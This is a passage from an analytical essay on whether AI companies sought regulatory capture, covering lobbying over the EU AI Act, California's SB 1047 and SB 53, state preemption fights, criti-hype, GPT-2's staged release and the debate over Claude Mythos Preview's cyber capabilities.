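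Many public-interest critics also used the word "capture", but their worry was nearly the opposite of Ng's. They feared that the companies would get weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and found them mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or an overemphasis on some goals over others. Fifteen of the 17 said that companies exerted this influence by helping to set the agenda, and Leach believes much the same happened in the Senate. An article for Brookings likewise judged licensing insufficient, especially if it covered only the most capable models. An agency that inspected only three frontier laboratories would not, for example, examine a landlord's biased screening software.

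A few weeks after testifying beside Altman, Marcus wrote in Communications of the ACM that he was worried about governments "making rules that entrench the incumbents, whilst doing too little for humanity". An expensive permit that involved no real inspection would do both. But the two complaints usually call for different remedies. Ng wanted Congress to drop licensing, whereas someone who feared weak rules might want licensing to cover more companies and give inspectors more power.

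Altman's position shifted over the next three years. Fortune (2025) reported that he returned to the Senate in May 2025 and stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down. Critics of weak regulation had feared this. By July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all calling for regulation, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) warned that start-ups and open-source developers would find a complex certification process much harder than those three companies would. Ng had said much the same about licensing in 2023.

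## What companies asked lawmakers for, 2022 to 2026

Ng and LeCun accused the leading laboratories of seeking strict rules, while most public-interest critics feared that companies would get weak rules or none. A company can also accept regulation and help write it, so that the law requires roughly what the company already does. Position papers, proposed amendments and spending reports are better evidence of which outcome a company is seeking than public warnings are, because executives who give such warnings rarely mention specific provisions.

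### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. Most would face few duties. Those put to a "high-risk" use, such as screening job applicants or helping the police, would face strict requirements, including human oversight. General-purpose models such as GPT-3 did not fit this scheme, because the same model can write a birthday card or rank job applicants. Lawmakers had to decide whether the duties should fall on the company that builds the model or on the firm that puts it to a high-risk use.

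In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute, one of the main groups worried about existential risk, asked the EU in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) to make every provider of a general-purpose model assess foreseeable misuse, register the model in an EU database and have an outside body check it before sale. The paper did not mention extinction, and a public-interest group could have made nearly all of its arguments. It cited research that found one such model was biased against Muslims, and a case in which a chatbot built on GPT-3 told someone to commit suicide. The institute also argued that if builders had no duties, small European firms would have to answer for faults in American models that they did not fully understand.

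OpenAI wanted something else. In June 2022 three of its employees told Commission officials they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, according to Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, who obtained the records under freedom-of-information law. That September OpenAI sent officials a white paper that asked for four main changes:

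- The draft exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the provider had reason to expect misuse anyway. OpenAI wanted to delete that condition and exempt providers that checked for misuse periodically and took reasonable steps against it.
- A parliamentary amendment would have made a system high-risk if it produced text that people could mistake for human writing. OpenAI wanted to rely instead on a separate duty to tell people when they were dealing with AI.
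- The draft required a new assessment after any substantial change to a system. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes that made the system safer.
- The draft treated education and employment as high-risk areas. OpenAI wanted to leave out minor uses, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check.

Some of the changes OpenAI asked for were reasonable. As OpenAI pointed out, a company that loses its exemption when it expects misuse has a reason not to look for it. Nobody benefits, either, if a fix for hate speech has to wait for an official. But the changes would also have let OpenAI decide, at least at first, whether its own precautions were good enough.

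The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and omitted the amendment on human-looking text. Providers of "foundation models", a new category for large models with many uses, got a shorter list of duties, which OpenAI told Perrigo it supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer, who works on AI at the digital-rights group Access Now, read the white paper as a request to "trust us to self-regulate". He said OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request, that the Act had changed a lot since, and that it supported the EU's goals.

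OpenAI was not solely responsible for the result. Google, Microsoft and the American government had also lobbied to put the burden on the firms that use the models. The government warned that duties on every provider would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). The white paper also predates Altman's Senate testimony by eight months, and Altman told senators that the models of 2023 did not need a licence. A person can consistently want light rules for GPT-3 and strict ones for a much more powerful successor. Altman's comments to reporters in London in May 2023, the month of that testimony, are harder to excuse. He said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

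The argument over foundation models intensified in the autumn, when Parliament, the Commission and the member states negotiated the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, obtained several of the companies' position papers from the Swedish government and quoted them at length in *Byte by byte* (2023). Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market. By 13 October it also wanted to confine the duties to the most capable models. A few days later Google asked negotiators to reject a special tier for those models. It compared such a tier to regulating how a factory builds cars instead of crash-testing them. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles. All three companies opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

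Corporate Europe Observatory also writes that talk of existential risk gave the companies access to politicians and distracted from present harms. But in the requests it quotes, the companies argued about cost, feasibility and who should carry the burden, without relying on that risk. Google even opposed the tier for models whose abilities might not be fully understood, the part of the Act closest to Hinton's and Bengio's fears. That tier would have covered only about ten providers, so it offered Google no advantage over start-ups.

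European start-ups wanted even less regulation. France, Germany and Italy proposed in November that makers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* connects the proposal to two companies that the French and German governments hoped would rival American ones, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French minister who advised Mistral and owned part of it, warned that the Act could "kill" the company. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told TIME that regulating only applications, which would exempt Mistral's own models, was the one way to prevent "US regulatory capture".

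On the other side, public-interest critics and existential-risk advocates broadly agreed that the law should cover general-purpose models. More than 50 experts and institutions had signed an AI Now report against exempting them. Chander thought even Parliament's version covered too little, and Bengio objected to weakening it.

The companies lost the main argument. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that the final Act regulates general-purpose models and has a narrower category for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Makers of models in that category must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The companies did better with exemptions. Google had asked in 2021 for open-source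 software to fall outside the law, and *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) points out that the final Act contains such an exemption, though not for high-risk systems.

The Act left the details to a voluntary code of practice, and companies then lobbied over the code. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported Corporate Europe Observatory's charge that the companies had pressed the Commission to weaken it. When the code came out in July 2025, Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which deals with the most advanced models, and not those on transparency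 and copyright. A public-interest critic could fairly cite that as a company accepting rules about extreme risks while avoiding rules about present harms.

### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. It gives a cleaner test than the AI Act, because it dealt almost entirely with the extreme risks that executives had described the year before. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of them. Their makers would have had to:

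- write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut the model down;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack;
- hire an independent auditor every year;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect employees who raised concerns.

Nobody would have needed a licence, and few start-ups could have afforded a model large enough to count.

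OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Companies have a good reason to prefer one national law to fifty state laws, but Congress had passed no such law, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no binding rules for the time being.

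Google and Meta also objected. Meta argued that the maker of an open-weight model might be held responsible for what other people did with it. Yew and Judge report that Meta and IBM's AI Alliance asked for open-source exceptions throughout the bill.

In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. Its main requests were to drop a proposed new regulator and to punish companies for disasters instead of policing their precautions in advance. Wiener accepted much of this. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Musk, who owned a competing laboratory, also supported the bill.

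Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and in an open letter with two colleagues they called it the bare minimum. Ng and LeCun opposed it, with Ng arguing that governments should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. These positions fit poorly with the account Ng and LeCun had given in October 2023, because OpenAI and Google, two of the three companies whose heads LeCun had accused of seeking regulatory capture, also opposed the bill.

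Public-interest groups split over the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored it together with the Center for AI Safety's political arm, but Mozilla worried about its effect on open models. Some of the companies' employees also disagreed with their employers, and more than 100 current and former staff of leading laboratories signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it.

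Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The threshold he objected to protects start-ups from the cost of regulation. He also wrote that the bill took no account of whether a company used its model in a risky setting, an objection close to what Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had told officials in Brussels.

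### The attempt to block state laws

While Congress was inactive, the states kept writing AI laws, and companies began to ask the federal government to stop them. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government be exempt from state AI rules. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

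State attorneys general, child-safety campaigners, musicians and people worried about existential risk all opposed the ban, mostly for different reasons. Amodei also opposed it, writing in the New York Times that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous, according to Singularity Weblog's *Above the Law*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but state legislators may hesitate to vote for a law that could leave rural voters without internet access. In 2026, administration officials were also pressing Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon safety bills, according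 to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. At about the same time, the administration was discussing government review of powerful models before release, an idea its officials had mocked.

Both sides put money into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who wanted light, national rules. Brockman gave as an individual, not on behalf of OpenAI. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up separate campaign groups to influence state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

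By then the White House was also alleging regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for the states' enthusiasm for regulation, which he said was damaging start-ups. Anthropic had both warned of danger and lobbied for rules, but the rule it was then supporting in California exempted start-ups and so was unlikely to harm them. Sacks was also a venture capitalist, and investors in new AI companies had their own interest in the outcome.

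### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Wiener left out the first bill's annual audits, shutdown switch and duty to take reasonable care.

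Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not oppose it outright, but asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared OpenAI some duplicated work, but also let a company satisfy California by signing a voluntary promise elsewhere. Trade associations representing the large technology firms lobbied against the bill.

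New York's RAISE Act, which Bores had sponsored, began as a stronger bill. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that month that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies, which does not fit the accusation that Anthropic wanted regulation in order to crush them. Bores replied that the bill did not apply to small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, though it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and said they would still prefer a federal law.

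Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 also included an audit requirement.

### Lobbying and other channels of influence

The companies spent more on lobbying as the number of bills grew. OpenAI reported $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million in 2024 for lobbying on all issues, not only AI. In Brussels, where companies declare their lobbying budgets in a public register, Corporate Europe Observatory counted €113 million a year for the whole technology sector in 2023, up from €97 million in 2021. The 2021 figure was already more than the drug, fossil-fuel, finance or chemical industries spent,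 according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

Money also buys access to officials. When Corporate Europe Observatory did its count, senior European Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The count shows who met officials but not what changed as a result, and officials writing technical rules need to talk to the people who build the technology.

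*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, the interview study by Wei and colleagues, describes subtler channels. Interviewees identified direct advocacy as important in 13 of the 17 interviews, the funding of academics in ten, and the control of information in nine, for instance when a company discloses little about how it trained a model. In seven, they mentioned status, because some politicians like to be seen with a famous chief executive. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about engineering details, where they know more than anyone else. Wei and colleagues also found that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. Still, most interviewees did not think that American policy was already captured, though there was hardly any AI regulation in the United States to judge when the interviews took place in early 2024.

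Yew and Judge argue that safety research can itself become a way to delay binding law. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that programmers could design software to reduce the burden the law places on them, as the makers of file-sharing networks had done with copyright. Yew and Judge apply this to the tests that laboratories use to find dangerous abilities in their models. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add certain safeguards if a model shows certain abilities, but also describe the science of testing as "nascent", and so too young for binding law. In their account, more research then makes the voluntary system look more scientific, which gives companies a reason to delay the law again. OpenAI used the word "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the American government, and Amodei made the argument about SB 1047 when he warned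 against legislating "too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge show how an argument can delay regulation, but not that a company uses it for that purpose. They also do not claim that the tests are useless or that companies invented the uncertainty. A company's purpose becomes clearer over time, because one that only wanted delay would presumably keep calling the science too young. Anthropic endorsed a binding law a year later, but that law required disclosure, which depends much less on the science than a legal duty to prevent harm does.

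News reports suggest that companies appealed to innovation more often than to fear. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 signs of capture in 100 articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common kind was an attempt to control the story, mainly by saying that regulation stifles innovation or creates red tape. Articles about lobbying will naturally contain examples of it, so this ranking is more useful than the total, which is weak evidence of how far the companies succeeded. The AI Now Institute likewise describes a "swift and aggressive" campaign to present AI regulation as an enemy of innovation.

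*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments about AI that people and organisations sent to American federal agencies. It concludes that comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil-society groups 2.3 times as many. Trade associations also cited more than individual firms and relied heavily on legal sources, so some companies may leave the detailed argument to their associations. However, the study counted citations and did not measure influence, and an official may give more weight to a phone call from a large company than to a university's footnotes.

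### Which kind of capture

The four largest participants in these disputes did not want the same things:

| Company | EU AI Act and its code | SB 1047 | State laws from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed "high-risk" status for its models; signed the code | Opposed | Asked for federal relief from state rules; wanted other agreements to satisfy SB 53 |
| Google | Opposed a stricter tier; signed the code | Opposed | Asked for federal law to override state laws |
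| Meta | Proposed changes to dozens of articles; refused the code | Opposed | Funded campaign groups in state elections |
| Anthropic | Signed the code | Asked for amendments, then cautious support | Opposed the ten-year ban; endorsed SB 53 |

Ng and LeCun's charge that large firms wanted strict rules fits this record worst. None of the American bills required a licence, so we can't tell from them how the companies would have responded to one. But the EU's assessment of high-risk systems before sale was fairly close to a licence, and OpenAI asked that it not cover its models. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews discussed the use of regulation against competitors. One economist thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars, which already kept most rivals out.

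OpenAI and Google mostly sought weaker rules. OpenAI's private requests clearly differed from its public warnings. Altman signed the extinction statement, but the company then opposed the American bill that dealt most directly with such risks. This doesn't prove that the warning was insincere, because people who fear a technology can still dislike a particular law about it, especially one that applies to them.

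Meta also wanted weak rules, but critics can't accuse it of using fear to get them, because its chief scientist had always said the danger from AI was remote.

Microsoft's position is harder to classify, but it seems to have been trying to shape the rules. It publicly supported licensing, and in Brussels it accepted duties for the most capable models but tried to remove the independent experts who would have checked them.

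Anthropic published its own safety framework in 2023, two years before SB 53 required one, and said at the time that the framework would not change how customers used its products. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that such a law appeals to a large company because it can put its existing practice into the statute, spend little more on compliance, and force its competitors to catch up. If Anthropic gained in this way, it did so at the expense of other companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The public may also have gained, because a company legally required to publish its safety framework can't quietly stop doing so when money is short.

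## Whether warnings advertise the product and hide who is responsible

A company can profit from a frightening warning even if no law changes. Critics argue that saying a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which attracts investors and customers. Dylan Baker of DAIR made much the same argument about the extinction statement in 2023. The charge came back in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent.

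In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) replied that a warning can be accurate and still be an advertisement, whether or not anyone intends it as one. An office manager who hears that AI could wipe out civilisation will presumably believe that it can also do routine work such as answering emails. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, also pointed to the money at stake, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock-market listings. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argued that stories about "rogue" AI systems win press coverage and impress investors.

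The argument works better for investors than for customers. Someone who buys an AI email assistant wants it to follow instructions, and the warnings are about machines that don't. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the ones he describes offer help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies, so the companies' paid advertising sells convenience. For an investor, a small chance of owning part of the most powerful technology in history may be worth a great deal even if the technology is dangerous, because extinction would also ruin the investors who stayed out.

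### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype", which critics now use for such warnings. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a phrase that Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applies to Coxon and Hubinger.

Vinsel originally had other people in mind. According to Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, one of his examples was Shoshana Zuboff, a well-known academic critic of surveillance by technology companies, who often repeated their marketing claims uncritically. Suppose an advertising firm boasts that it can steer what shoppers buy. A critic who warns that the firm controls people's minds has accepted that boast without checking whether the advertisements work. Journalists do this too. Vice admitted in a podcast about Vinsel's idea that its own technology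 reporters were often fond of criti-hype.

In 2024 Vinsel added that progressive academics often deplore the harm technology does but choose to study the latest fashionable invention, which hardly anyone uses yet and has not hurt anybody (NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his argument). Public-interest critics say something similar about AI safety researchers, but Vinsel was talking about critics of technology.

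By October 2026, the meaning of "criti-hype" had changed. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Vinsel used the word to fault critics for failing to check a claim, while Jones uses it to fault companies for making one to promote themselves. Vinsel's meaning is more useful for judging a warning, because anyone can check whether a claim has evidence behind it, but only the speaker knows why they made it.

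### GPT-2

Critics accused OpenAI of using danger as publicity long before ChatGPT. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text, in *Better language models and their implications*. It withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and released a much smaller one, calling this an experiment in responsible disclosure. It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, and did not mention extinction as a reason.

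Some researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was a sensible precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) recalled that August. Jeremy Howard set out the case for releasing the model in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), where he noted that OpenAI itself was not sure the decision was right, but had written that AI researchers would eventually have to face the question.

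OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, to give time to study the risks between releases. When it published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

We can't tell from nine quiet months whether the warning was a stunt. If a company takes precautions and nothing bad happens, the danger may have been small or the precautions may have worked. But OpenAI did benefit from the attention, as MIT Technology Review wrote that GPT-2 had "catapulted" it into the public eye. At the time, OpenAI had little evidence that anyone would misuse the model on a large scale.

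### Which executives give the warnings

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction from AI, and found that most of them had dismissed the idea or avoided it. If talk of extinction were good for business, one would expect executives throughout the industry to engage in it. Elon Musk was the only current head of such a company to say explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven.

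This is good evidence against the idea that Big Tech as a whole promotes the fear, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon already made enormous profits from other products and did not need to persuade anyone that they would one day build a superhuman machine. A young laboratory that loses money and wants billions of dollars more does need investors to believe something like that.

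Lovely also found that the leaders of those laboratories had grown more optimistic. In June 2015 Sam Altman said AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build "great companies" first. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. That October, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a long essay about how good the future could be. Lovely thought the companies no longer needed frightening stories to attract money, if they ever had, and now worried more about regulation.

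A cynic could accept all of this and still argue that Altman talked about extinction while it helped OpenAI attract donors and staff, and stopped when it might have put off customers or encouraged regulators. He may simply have changed his mind. The trend Lovely described did not last at Anthropic. By the autumn of 2026, as the company was preparing to sell shares, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down.

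### Alexander's three arguments

In October 2026, after several weeks of such warnings, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the cynical explanations were plainly false. He gave three reasons.

Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, as well as Hinton and Bengio. He also cites people who left the companies at a cost to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but is not worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

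Another argument is that company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology, and a 62-page record of the conversation survives. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in a podcast interview that he hoped competing organisations could cooperate on safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company would raise more money and win.

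Finally, Alexander thinks that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". It is a risky way to sell software, because warning that a product might kill everyone on Earth can attract regulators, lawsuits and demands to withdraw it, as well as publicity.

The first two arguments are strong evidence that executives did not invent the fear to sell a product, and Hinton had made much the same point to Andrew Ng when recalling his own departure from Google. But they do not show whether the fear sells the product anyway. Investors may even favour founders who hold it sincerely. Suppose ten people ask for money to build AI. Nine promise a useful office tool, while the tenth honestly believes the technology will transform the world or destroy it, and asks for a hundred times as much. If investors choose the tenth, a frightened person ends up running a large company without anyone having lied.

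### Sincere people can be wrong

David Karpf, a professor of media and politics, takes this middle position in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), published two days after Coxon's resignation. He wrote that the people giving the warnings meant them, but "just because *they* believe *it* doesn't mean *we* should believe *them*". In his view, nearly all AI safety researchers belong to the rationalists, an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well, and they have talked one another into extreme conclusions. He considers the resulting publicity for AI a by-product.

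Karpf's point weakens Alexander's appeal to independent experts. Agreement among fifty people counts for much less if they all learned the belief from the same few websites than if they reached it separately. But this doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio became worried after decades of work on neural networks. People in a close community can also be right, so Karpf still needs an argument about the machines themselves. He is also wrong to write that these researchers don't believe governments should regulate AI companies. The pause letter called for a government moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored California's SB 1047.

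Gary Marcus made a more useful distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, so he could testify to what people there were thinking, but he had no such authority on whether humanity would die out. Marcus thought extinction by 2030 was very unlikely.

Much of this argument confuses whether a warning is sincere, who benefits from it, and whether it is true. The story of the Baptists and the bootleggers separates these questions. Kokotajlo risked two million dollars, which suggests that he was sincere but doesn't show that he was right about AI.

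Critics who mention the trillion-dollar listings are right that the companies have something to sell, but their case would be stronger if they could show that warnings raise a company's value. One could compare what investors paid after a launch that came with a warning with what they paid after a launch of an equally capable model that didn't. Neither side has produced such a comparison.

### Claude Mythos Preview

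People could check a narrow warning from Anthropic within weeks, unlike a prediction of extinction, which nobody can yet check against the outcome. On 7 April 2026 the company announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to be made generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access to the model, including up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair their systems.

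Many people suspected that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were marketing. An expert quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that Anthropic was boasting of a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate, and was "planting seeds in the hype garden". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, in the newsletter of Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, said the caution might be justified but saw "elements of a publicity stunt", as with GPT-2. Newport pointed out in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Anthropic had made nearly the same boast about an earlier model, Opus 4.6, which had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on one well-known test, up from 66.6 for Opus 4.6, which was an improvement but hardly a new kind of ability.

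The day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, Marcus published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that Anthropic had switched off some of the protections a real attacker would face, that models anyone could download could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the new model was only incrementally better than recent ones.

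Some of the doubters were less certain. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the odds at 50/50, although he hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that takes the risk of extinction very seriously, and had made an alarming video about the model. The Decoder thought that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2019, had presented real evidence, namely thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers.

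Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model itself. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reported a step up from earlier models, which were already improving fast. The clearest gain was in simulated attacks that take many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it before. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

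The fullest check is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which gathered the public evidence that June. It distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it, since many flaws are hard to turn into a working attack.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit flaws into a single index and followed models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

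The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, these organisations were spending far more on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The best evidence for this comes from curl, a data-transfer program whose code experts had checked unusually thoroughly, partly with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, by contrast, judged the model as good as elite human researchers, though the model had not found any new kind of flaw.

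Marcus was partly right. Epoch AI mentions a start-up's finding that small models anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But his claim that the improvement was only incremental doesn't hold for exploiting flaws. His point about protections doesn't account for that improvement either, because one of the tests on which Mythos Preview gained most leaves the standard protections on.

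In June, Anthropic released models of the same class more widely. Marcus responded in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describing a routine of "scare, hype, release". He noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all now at Anthropic, had co-written the GPT-2 announcement, and that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the April warning. He asked, in effect, why anyone could now pay to use the model if it had been too dangerous in April.

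Part of the answer is that the public got a somewhat different version, Claude Fable 5, which came with safeguards. *Behold Mythos!* explains that the model may, for example, refuse a cybersecurity request or pass it to a weaker model. The organisations in Project Glasswing had also had two months to make repairs. It might be reasonable to give such organisations early access so that they can fix weaknesses before others learn how to exploit them.

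Still, Marcus may be right about the advertising. A company that gives a powerful product only to chosen partners makes it look valuable, and Anthropic's valuation did rise, though investors may have been paying for the model's abilities rather than responding to the warning. The case shows that a warning can be both good publicity and largely true. But it concerned hacking, and a model's skill at breaking into computers is not evidence that it would try to escape human control.

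### Blaming the machine

A warning can also affect whom people blame. The pause letter described laboratories racing to build ever more powerful "digital minds" that not even their creators could reliably control. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors objected to this language in a joint reply. They argued that people who think a program has a mind trust its output too readily. Such people also begin to see the program, rather than the company, as the one acting, even though the company chose the training data, decided how much testing was enough and put the program on sale. Gebru and her colleagues held that the people who build the system are accountable, not the system.

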